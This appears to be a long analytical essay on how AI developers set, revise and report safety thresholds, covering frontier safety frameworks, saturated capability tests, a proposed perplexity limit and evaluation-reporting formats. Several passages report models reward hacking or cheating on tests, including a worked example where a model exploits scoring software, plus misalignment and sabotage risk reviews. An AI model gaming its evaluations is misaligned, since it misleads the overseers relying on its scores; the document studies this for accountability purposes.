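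New York City's 2021 law on hiring software requires annual audits that compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, but it does not set how large a difference counts as a failure. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites the law as an example of one whose scope appears too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. An auditor can calculate selection rates without checking whether the tool measures anything relevant to the job or works for disabled applicants.

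### Whether a pass predicts safe behaviour

A pass mark is most useful if models that pass cause less harm than models that fail. The Chinese system makes this hard to check, because models that fail the official test should not reach the public. Researchers could still compare models that scored 91% with models that scored 99% to see whether the higher-scoring models produced fewer complaints. The standard requires developers to monitor their services and fix the problems they find, but it does not require them to compare those problems with the earlier scores.

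Euronews (2026) describes a study in *PNAS Nexus* in which researchers put more than 100 questions about state politics to chatbots from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models, including DeepSeek and ChatGLM, were more likely to refuse or to give inaccurate answers. The researchers chose the questions themselves, so the behaviour regulators want seems to extend beyond the developers' own question banks, at least on political topics.

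This is weak support for the test. The study did not compare models that passed with models that failed, and training, filters or fear of punishment could have produced the same behaviour without any pass mark. Refusing to discuss Taiwan is also not what most people outside China would mean by safety, and inaccurate answers to political questions might even count as a safety failure under another country's criteria.

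AILuminate provides more direct evidence about conditions outside the test. In October 2025, MLCommons published an early version of a second benchmark, which uses jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). The safety scores of text models fell by about 20 percentage points on average. A good grade on ordinary prompts is therefore little help in predicting how a model will respond to a determined attacker. It may still be a reasonable guide to how the model treats ordinary users, who greatly outnumber attackers, but the jailbreak results do not show whether it is.

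When MLCommons researchers released a forerunner of AILuminate in 2024, they warned that a good result does not show that a system is safe. Regulators could therefore block the release of a system that fails a test and let one that passes move on to other tests. The Chinese authorities do something similar by adding their own examination.

### Hidden questions, revisions and comparisons

Supporters of fixed tests can answer several of these objections while still setting criteria in advance. Keeping the questions hidden is the most direct protection against training for the test. AILuminate's practice set also allows a comparison like SecureBio's between shared and private tasks. If a model scored much better on the practice prompts than on the hidden ones, that would suggest the developer had trained on the practice prompts.

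However, outsiders cannot check hidden questions for mistakes or bias. Developers who fail may also not know what to fix, as the person quoted by Language Log complained. An examiner could reduce this problem by publishing the categories, the scoring rules and some retired questions, and giving each developer a separate score for each category. This would reveal less than releasing all the questions, though the Chinese authorities do not seem to offer this much.

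Revisions can keep a test current, but they make it harder to compare results over time. If a model scores 92% in January and its successor scores 94% on a different question bank in June, the successor may be safer or the June questions may be easier. Testers can run both models on both banks, much as METR re-tested older models when it changed its suite. They should also set the date of the next revision before they see the results, because otherwise a developer that has just failed could press for a new test.

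Comparison between developers depends on who controls the questions and the pass mark:

| Rules | Who writes the questions | Who sets the pass mark | Can readers compare two developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese national standard | Each developer | The standard | Not reliably, because the banks differ |
| AI Act, Article 9(8) | Each developer | Each developer | Only if both choose the same test |
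| EU Code of Practice | Developers and their evaluators | Each developer | Only if both choose the same test |
| AILuminate | MLCommons | MLCommons | Yes, for the same version |

The first row shows why a common pass mark is not enough. If one developer writes easier questions than another, it can reach 90% with a less safe model. Chinese regulators can correct for this with their own examination, but customers who see only the developers' scores cannot.

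If MLCommons overlooks a hazard in a shared test, no developer's grade will reflect it, whereas a dozen developers writing their own questions might not all miss it. Regulators could reduce that risk by requiring each developer to run the shared test and add questions about its own product's hazards, with separate scores for the two parts.

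## Who changes the thresholds, and in which direction

A developer that sets its own threshold can usually change it too. Safety frameworks best show how often this happens, because the company that promises to act at a threshold also bears the burden of keeping the promise. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve developers with a framework by December 2025.

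### How three frameworks changed

In the first RSP, Anthropic defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. The main changes up to July 2026 for Anthropic, and up to the end of 2025 for the other two, were these:

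| Version and date | Earlier text | Later text | Nearest model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Test again after three months of improvements | Test again after six months | A week before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Loosened |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | One threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction | A second threshold, for help to state programmes | Seven weeks before Claude Opus 4 | Tightened |
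| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Protect models from theft by insiders | Sophisticated insiders fall outside the requirement | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 | Loosened |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Pause if safeguards are not ready | No unilateral commitment to pause | The month Anthropic first had a Mythos-class model | Loosened |
| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Short definitions of two thresholds | Longer definitions | Version 3.4 came a week before the cut-off date for a risk report | Unclear |
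| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Track the risk of persuasion | Persuasion no longer tracked | One day before o3 | Loosened |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | "High" includes helping an expert develop a novel biological threat | Such help counts only if the threat is "highly dangerous", and then as "Critical" | One day before o3 | Loosened |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | No exception for rivals' conduct | OpenAI may relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without them | One day before o3 | Loosened |
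| DeepMind 2.0, February 2025 | No section on models that deceive their developers | Section added | One day before an experimental Gemini 2.0 Pro | Tightened |
| DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | No threshold for harmful manipulation | Threshold added | Eight weeks before Gemini 3 Pro | Tightened |

The developers gave reasons for several of these changes. Anthropic wanted longer intervals between tests to avoid rushed elicitation. It also admitted finishing one set of evaluations three days late and being unclear about where to record changes to its placeholder tests. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework and into its product usage rules. Five months later DeepMind added a threshold for much the same risk, so two companies evaluating similar models changed their criteria in opposite directions.

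Six of the nine changes with a clear direction loosened the framework. If loosening and tightening were equally likely, six or more of nine changes would loosen it about 25% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of a tendency to loosen. The changes also differ greatly in importance, since a commitment to pause matters much more than a testing interval.

Timing is not conclusive either. Several of the looser thresholds came within days of a release, but so did one of DeepMind's stricter ones. A launch may simply prompt companies to reread and revise these documents. OpenAI's case is somewhat more worrying because it judged o3 under its new framework, though it must have finished most of its o3 testing before publishing that framework.

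The most important change is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its RSP. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It also drops a commitment to stop and adds duties for Anthropic to explain itself, including regular Risk Reports with external review. Anthropic argued that its tests had left some models in a zone of ambiguity, where it could neither rule out a dangerous ability nor make a strong public case for one. It also pointed to slow government action and doubted that one company could achieve the security required at the highest levels by itself.

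Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy, including when competitors made no similar commitments, so it had not broken the letter of the policy, though many readers had taken the commitment to pause as binding.

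Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons among the changes since the previous report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi describes the definitions as going from simple statements to more detailed ones. More detail could make a threshold easier to apply, but it could also add conditions that a model has to meet before it counts as dangerous.

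### How much the frameworks commit anyone to

It is hard to notice when a vague promise has been weakened. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

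The study predates RSP 3.0, so the 34% does not apply to Anthropic's current policy. The study also scored companies' written commitments, which may be more or less than what they do, and judged a young industry by the standards of much older ones.

Their detailed findings show that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached, and the companies used phrases like "may consider" for actions as drastic as pausing development. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks. The frameworks therefore had few firm criteria and few commitments to open-ended testing, which are what the two sides of the argument over pre-specification want.

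Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. They argue that, without change logs and stated reasons, outsiders cannot easily distinguish a legitimate adaptation from a retreat. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors. This could weaken safeguards across the industry, because each developer that relaxes a safeguard gives others a precedent to cite.

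California's SB-53 gives companies another reason to be vague. It requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it. The fines deter developers from breaking their commitments, but also from writing them down. Calvin complained that Anthropic had created a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its RSP, with no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Amodei again cited the need for flexibility.

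### When models outgrow the test

A threshold can become weaker in practice while its wording stays the same, because the test attached to it becomes too easy. Chris Painter, then METR's policy director, warned about this in a February 2025 talk, *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*. Painter (2025) explained that developers were relying on an inability argument, in which they gave a model harder and harder tasks until it failed some, then concluded that it lacked the dangerous ability. METR had spent months building research tasks that took people eight hours, and models already did about as well on them as people did in two hours. Painter also noticed that it was easy for system cards to slip from a claim to have found the upper limit of a model's ability into something closer to exploratory analysis.

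A year later, Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4.6. Its February 2026 system card reported that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability, meaning that the scores were too close to the maximum to rule anything out. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

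Anthropic disclosed the switch in the card, but it had not published a rule for how many of the 16 respondents would have to say yes before it changed its conclusion. In the hypothetical hacking test, this would be like seeing the model solve 39 of the 40 tasks and then asking the developer's staff whether the model could break into a real company.

In its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) criticised the report's use of a staff survey. The sample was small, the respondents were poorly calibrated, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Even if recorded correctly, 16 answers of "no" would be compatible with up to about 17% of a larger staff disagreeing. Employees may also share blind spots and an interest in a release, which a larger sample would not fix. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found that the report did not adequately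 support that conclusion.

A saturated test does not prove that a model is dangerous, because evaluators design many of these tests so that only a low score is informative. It matters whether the developer acts cautiously when it can no longer rule out an ability. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers to adapt, has a strict rule that a developer in this position must put the matching safeguards in place or halt until it can.

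Developers have sometimes followed a rule like this. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against biological weapons because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, without definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, and both companies described their decisions as precautionary. With Opus 4.6, however, Anthropic treated the threshold for automated research as not crossed, though it still wrote a report on the risk of sabotage, one of the steps that crossing the threshold would have required.

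The replacement measures have also changed quickly. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of unofficial notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic combined scores on many benchmarks into a single index, which can track a trend after individual tests saturate. But Anthropic introduced the index into its RSP evaluations while assessing that same model. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that by September, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 included an estimate that progress had sped up by at least 1.5 times. In about seven months, Anthropic had moved from test scores to a staff survey and then to an estimated rate of progress.

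### Agreement on the risk and doubts about the method

Anthropic's judgement of its own models became less favourable during this period. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, because the best task-based tests had saturated.

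In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the section's conclusion was right. They based this mainly on the models' still-limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

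This agreement is less reassuring than it may seem. Once a model becomes more capable, limited ability is no longer a reason for confidence, and the conclusion would have to depend on the rest of the case. If the methods would give much the same result whether the risk was low or moderate, a rating of "low" is weak evidence of safety.

The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

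Two weeks later METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much deeper access. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A companion study estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before (plausible range about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" already looked crossed.

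This dispute did not require any edit to the RSP. If a doubling counts as "dramatic", METR's central estimate is at the threshold and the range extends well to either side, so whoever interprets the word decides the outcome. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outside readers can't settle the matter themselves. Anthropic explained that the details could help other AI developers move faster.

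### A shared limit on perplexity

Agreeing on a common threshold is one way to stop a company from moving its own. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 22 November 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen, and lower is better. Developers usually quote its logarithm, called the loss. On OpenAI's current test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Assuming natural logarithms, GPT-4's loss is equivalent to choosing between about 2.5 equally likely tokens. An OpenAI model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or about 2.1 tokens.

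Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. None of them would cross it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as finding a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and acknowledged that applying the standards would take some judgement.

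The proposal would solve two problems with safety frameworks. Perplexity saturates more slowly than a set of tasks, so a developer would have less need to replace the test every few months. A company that wanted to loosen a shared limit would have to persuade its rivals or publicly break the agreement.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The main one is that loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not reflect the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures with which he compared loss and overall capability in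 OpenAI's models:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.

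Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure once it becomes a target. A limit on only the first stage of training could push them to rely more on the second stage, where badly designed rewards can encourage reward hacking. This could make models less trustworthy at the same level of ability, even though the limit is meant to reduce risk.

Pachocki had already listed advances outside the first stage of training and the difficulty of comparing developers as weaknesses of the measure. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, which no competitor can use. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that differences in training data and in how models divide text into tokens also change the score. A binding limit would need a common set of hidden texts, like AILuminate's hidden prompts, and an independent party to run the test.

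A limit at a loss of 0.70 would also specify exactly when developers must stop, but not which dangers they would be avoiding. Pachocki accepts that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and he does not know what will appear below 0.70. Such a limit may be acceptable if the aim is to gain time for better monitoring, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that a model just short of it is safe.

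Kaplan would combine capability scores taken after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up research. He also wants outside auditors inside the companies, and a waiting period before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. Combining measures covers more of what matters than a single number would, but it leaves more room for discretion. If the measures conflict, someone has to decide how to weigh them, and Anthropic and OpenAI have not settled who will do so.

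### Learning or self-serving revision

One reasonable reading of this record is that companies were learning. Early frameworks dealt with models that did not exist yet, and some of their thresholds targeted the wrong thing. Painter described moving from worry about models copying themselves across the internet to worry about models automating AI research, which is a change of mind and not a concession. The tests that saturated had become too easy. Companies have also made changes against their own interests. In August 2026, Anthropic downgraded its February verdict on one type of chemical and biological risk after discovering that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months on 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

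The same record is also consistent with developers changing thresholds to benefit themselves. A developer benefits when a test for dangerous abilities comes back negative, and when it can replace a test that has stopped coming back negative. Companies narrowed security requirements and dropped risk categories within days of major releases. In the month it first had a Mythos-class model, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, which was becoming more likely to matter.

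Not every change fits neatly into either category. Anthropic dropped the pause partly because of what other companies and governments were doing, and not mainly because it had learned that its thresholds were in the wrong place, so even a perfect test would not have saved the commitment. Painter had described an escape clause for this situation, which would let a developer continue if stopping would make things worse, but require it to notify the authorities and argue for state intervention. Such a clause would at least establish in advance the company's obligations to the public if it continued.

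Whenever a developer changes a threshold, it could provide the most informative evidence by applying both the old and new versions to its next model and publishing both results, as METR did when it replaced its task suite. If the results match, the change did no immediate harm. If only the old version would have required stronger safeguards, readers would know that the change spared the company from adding them. Among the changes in the table, OpenAI could have done this for o3 on persuasion with little extra work.

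Dates would also help if they showed when a company first proposed a change and when it first saw the results. A publication date shows neither. *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* would have a committee approve changes at least two weeks before they take effect, with a changelog and a public justification. This is better than current practice at many companies, but the committee could still approve a change a month after the test, as long as the change took effect at least two weeks later. The newsletter post *Same Song, New Ticker* similarly complains that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date before the company delayed training its next model from November to January. The writer still believes there was a delay, because Anthropic mentioned one in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

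Researchers could also look for a pattern across every developer's revisions. They would ask people who do not know the developer or its test results to judge whether each revision loosened or tightened the framework. If loosening and tightening were equally likely, 21 or more of 30 revisions would be loosenings only about 2% of the time. The researchers would then compare developers whose models were close to a threshold with developers whose models were far below it. If developers are revising criteria because they have learned how to write better ones, the revisions should be similar in both groups. If loosening is concentrated where a threshold was about to block a release, self-interest becomes a much more plausible explanation.

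## How report formats record changes made during testing

When a developer loosens its safety framework, outsiders can compare the old and new versions. A change that evaluators make partway through a test is much harder to spot, because it may be recorded only in their own files. Readers find out only if the report mentions the change, and whether it does depends partly on the template or checklist the evaluators follow.

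To judge a change made during testing, a reader needs to know whether the evaluators set their criteria beforehand, and when. The reader also needs to know what the evaluators changed, why, who decided, and what the result would have been without the change.

### The rule for clinical trials

Medical researchers already have a rule for this in CONSORT, the main guideline for reporting randomised trials. Under its 2025 edition, researchers should give the date they registered the trial and say where to find the protocol and analysis plan. Under a separate item, they should report important changes made after the trial began, including any unplanned outcomes or analyses, and give the reason for each.

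The item does not require researchers to say who approved a change or to report the result under the original plan. It also works only if someone enforces it, as shown by the undeclared changes that the COMPare study found.

### Five sets of reporting advice

AI evaluators have no reporting guideline with CONSORT's standing, but several groups have proposed formats since 2025. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the context of an evaluation, such as who the auditors were and what access they had. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) combines a long checklist with a website that automatically compiles published results.

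The other two are less formal. OpenAI published its playbook for outside evaluators in May 2026, and SecureBio has published its own practices, which build on AEF-1. The table compares all five with CONSORT.

| Format | Criteria set beforehand | Date | Changes | Reason | Who decided | Result with and without the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Report states whether they were | "Before" or "after" the run is enough | Changes to an outside designer's method; new interpretations after registration | Yes, for changes to a designer's method | Only how the developer handled disputes over interpretation | Only if the developer tested alternative conditions |
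| Audit Cards, by Staufer and colleagues | Not a main feature | Not a main feature | Later events that would make the findings obsolete | Justification of methods in general | Not a main feature | Not a main feature |
| Evaluation Cards checklist, by Ghosh and colleagues | Yes, registered before the run | Yes, in a form others can verify | Yes, with a timestamp | Yes | No | Effect on comparability, but not both results |
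| Evaluation Cards, published card | Link to a registration | Left to outside registries | Left to outside registries | Left to outside registries | Left to outside registries | Left to outside registries |
| Playbook, by OpenAI | Only the choice of harnesses, when comparing models | No | Harness changes between evaluations; disqualified successes | Yes, for disqualified successes | No | Yes, for disqualified successes |
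| Practices of SecureBio | No | No | Errata after publication | Not specified | No | No |
| CONSORT 2025 | Yes | Date of registration | Yes, if important | Yes | No | No |

The Evaluation Cards checklist comes closest to CONSORT and is stricter in calling for a timestamp on each deviation. None of the formats clearly requires evaluators to report who approved a change, although a developer has an obvious conflict of interest when it approves changes that could affect its own score.

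### Whether the criteria came first

To get full credit under STREAM, a developer must give the scores that would indicate a dangerous ability or its absence, and state whether it chose them before or after running the test. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to choose the scores before, but they grade only the quality of the reporting, so a developer that admitted choosing them afterwards could still get full credit. Staufer and colleagues scored reports similarly. A report that stated that nobody had reviewed the work, and justified this, could receive the top mark for review.

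Grading this way is reasonable because a developer that loses marks for honesty may stop volunteering the information. But an answer of "before" is weak without a date, because the developer could have chosen its threshold after trying the test on an early version of the model.

Under STREAM's separate criterion for the overall conclusion, the developer describes what evidence would have changed its mind and states whether it registered that interpretation publicly or with a credible outsider. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical developer that will move its model to a higher risk tier if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that more than half of an expert panel calls for stronger safeguards. The developer sends the rule to the British and American government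 institutes before testing. A combined rule is more useful than a separate threshold for each test because it also specifies what the developer will do when their results conflict.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared STREAM with the early 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three reports specified concretely what results would have led to a different conclusion. OpenAI had "indicative thresholds" but kept them internal. Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks without explaining how it would combine the results into a judgement.

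All three reports came out before STREAM, so they show what developers chose to disclose without the standard and can't show how well developers follow it. The sample is also small, and all three researchers had helped to write STREAM, though they sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections before finalising them.

Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may have good reasons to weigh its evidence as a whole instead of committing to a formula. They still want it to publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk than expected. The developer could revise its interpretation as it learned more, but under STREAM it would have to acknowledge the revision, so readers could see both the original expectation and the change.

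### Changes to scoring and set-up

A report can disclose a choice of scoring method and still leave readers with the wrong impression. Reed and colleagues give the example of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer to each question, and its o3 report stated this. SecureBio later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to pick out every correct answer:

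| Version | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the single correct answer | 59% | 59% |
| Choose all the correct answers | 35% | 44% |

On the easier version, o3 seemed no better at virology than its predecessor, possibly because both had reached the highest score the format could usefully measure. On the harder one, it was nine percentage points ahead. SecureBio made its recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI had not ignored it. But readers would need both sets of results, not just the name of the version OpenAI used, to work out what difference the choice made.

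STREAM partly covers changes made during testing. It requires developers who change an outside designer's scoring to acknowledge and briefly justify the change. They must also report results under major alternative conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, or state that they did not test any. But the rule about changing a designer's scoring does not clearly apply when a developer changes its own test midway. Such a change would come under a more general requirement to flag scoring details that could meaningfully affect the results, and developers may disagree about which details those are.

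OpenAI gives more specific advice on cheating, prompted by the rescoring of GPT-5.4. It says reports should identify which apparent successes the evaluators disqualified, explain why, and show how much the result depends on that judgement. It also wants evaluators to describe their harness choices and report when these change between evaluations. This would cover a switch of software from one evaluation to the next, as in METR's Time Horizon 1.1, but the wording does not clearly cover a switch during a single evaluation.

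OpenAI's playbook also recommends that outside evaluators run at least a baseline of its models in Codex, the company's own coding agent, even if they then build something better. If the evaluators later change their harness, the baseline could give readers a score from a set-up that stayed the same. The evaluators would need to record which version of Codex they used, since an update could change the baseline too.

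The Evaluation Cards checklist covers changes most thoroughly. Ghosh and colleagues drew it up from 730 recommendations in 52 papers on evaluation practice. Under the checklist, evaluators register their hypotheses, methods, decision criteria and expected performance after building a test and before running it. They then record every deviation with its time and justification. If they change how they prompt the model during the test, they explain how this affects comparison with the planned conditions.

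Most of this does not appear on the cards that readers see. The website fills in each card from public sources, and Ghosh and colleagues left out process decisions because these are seldom documented publicly. They feared that evaluators would not adopt a format with many fields to complete by hand, as has happened with earlier documentation schemes. So the card has a field for a link to a preregistration, and the registry is supposed to hold the rest. This seems a sensible way to cover thousands of models with little effort, but it works only if evaluators preregister their evaluations.

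### Changes after the report comes out

Audit Cards deal mainly with changes after the evaluation. Staufer and colleagues want auditors to state "obsolescence criteria", the events that would make their findings out of date, such as substantial further training of the model, changes to other components of the system, or a new context of use. This is also a form of pre-specification, because auditors set the criteria before anyone knows what the developer will do next. Readers would then know when to stop relying on an old score, but they would not know whether the evaluators had altered the scoring to get it.

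SecureBio publishes errata if it discovers an error in a report or changes its opinion. Including changes of opinion is useful because an evaluator may reinterpret a correct score. SecureBio also promises a time-stamped changelog, but only for the page describing its practices, not for individual tests. A reader could use it to check whether SecureBio changed its redaction policy between two assessments, for example, but not whether it dropped a task from one of them. The EvalEval Coalition, which runs the Evaluation Cards website, lets users report wrong or missing numbers with a source, and keeps versions of its corrections.

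### A change record for three disqualified successes

Suppose the model in the invented hacking test appears to solve 21 of the 40 tasks, or 52.5%, which is enough to trigger stronger safeguards. The evaluators then discover that it exploited the scoring software on three of the 21, and they stop counting those as successes. The score falls to 18 out of 40, or 45%, and the developer no longer has to add the safeguards.

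A report could cover this in one sentence: "We excluded three successes due to reward hacking." That would be true, but a suspicious reader could not tell whether the evaluators had applied their rule fairly or looked for a way under the threshold. A fuller record might contain these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registered rule | A task counts as solved only if the model retrieves the secret file from the target machine (2 March) |
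| Registered threshold | 20 of 40 tasks; unchanged (2 March) |
| First result | 21 of 40, or 52.5% (16 March) |
| Change | Tasks 7, 19 and 32 count as unsolved (19 March) |
| Reason | The scoring software accepted the secret text from any source; in these runs, the model copied it from the software's own folder |
| Type of change | Correction of the software to match the registered rule |
| Runs checked | All 40, both for exploits and for faults that made a task unsolvable; the reviewers found no others |
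| Who decided | An engineer who knew the score proposed the change; two outside reviewers who had not seen the total approved it |
| Revised result | 18 of 40, or 45%; dropping the three tasks would give 18 of 37, or 48.6% |
| Effect on the decision | The first result triggers stronger safeguards; neither revised figure does |
| Still unknown | Whether the model could have solved the three tasks honestly |

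The registered rule already required the model to take the file from the target machine, so the evaluators were correcting software that had failed to apply that rule. If the plan had said only that the model must "obtain the secret text", the same decision would have added a new rule after the result was known, and readers would have reason to be more sceptical.

The entry on runs checked guards against a less obvious bias, because evaluators who examine only the 21 successes can lower the score but not raise it. Some of the 19 failures may also be wrong, perhaps because a file was missing or a machine crashed. OpenAI lists both problems among the things that distort results, and recommends that evaluators review samples for them in every assessment. In this example, if two of the failures were faulty and the model solved those tasks after a repair, the score would return to 20.

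The last entry could also reverse the decision. Marking the three tasks as unsolved treats the model as unable to do them, even though the model never made an honest attempt. If it had a 45% chance of solving each one properly, it would solve at least two of the three about 43% of the time, which would meet the threshold. The evaluators could repair the software and rerun the three tasks. They should record the rerun as a further change, decide beforehand to count one attempt at each task, and report the outcome either way.

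A developer following the playbook would record what changed, why, and what effect it had. The Evaluation Cards checklist would add the registered rule and the dates, and STREAM would at least show whether the threshold was set before the run. Evaluators could follow all three without reporting who approved the change or whether the person who proposed it knew the score.

Filling in such a record for every run would be tedious, and separate tables for the dozens of AISI runs in which GPT-5.4 cheated would not help readers. Evaluators could instead write one record for each kind of change and list the runs it affected. CONSORT limits its item to "important" changes, but that may be too loose for a test with a threshold. In the hacking test, three changes that look trivial separately can together decide the outcome. A safer rule would be to report every scoring change that evaluators make after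 seeing any results, unless it could not affect a score.

### What the audit of public results measured

Ghosh and colleagues also used their system to examine how completely people report AI evaluations in general. They collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one basic detail that another team would need to repeat the test. The details most often missing were the limit on output length and the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' entries contained none of these basic details, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

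The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation in the researchers' scheme, equivalent to three of its 28 fields. The field for a preregistration link was empty for every benchmark.

These figures do not measure undisclosed changes. A missing temperature setting makes a result hard to repeat, but it does not show that anyone changed the setting during the test. The evaluators in the hacking example could also publish every setting without mentioning the three disqualified successes. Counting undisclosed changes would require comparing original plans with final reports, as the COMPare team did for medical trials, but these data don't allow that because the collection has no linked plans.

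The documentation figure probably also overstates how little evaluators write down. The website takes much of its benchmark information from a separate set of automatically generated cards, which it had matched to only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark may therefore score poorly partly because it has no card, even if its designers published a detailed paper. Similarly, an empty preregistration field could mean that nobody registered a plan or that the software did not find one. The collection also covers AI benchmarks of all kinds, most of which have little to do with whether a developer should release a model.

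When more than one organisation reported the same measurement, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Different set-ups could explain many of these gaps, though the threshold doesn't allow for chance variation. But only one party reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, so readers usually can't compare scores to spot a difference in method.

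### Keeping a record when the details are secret

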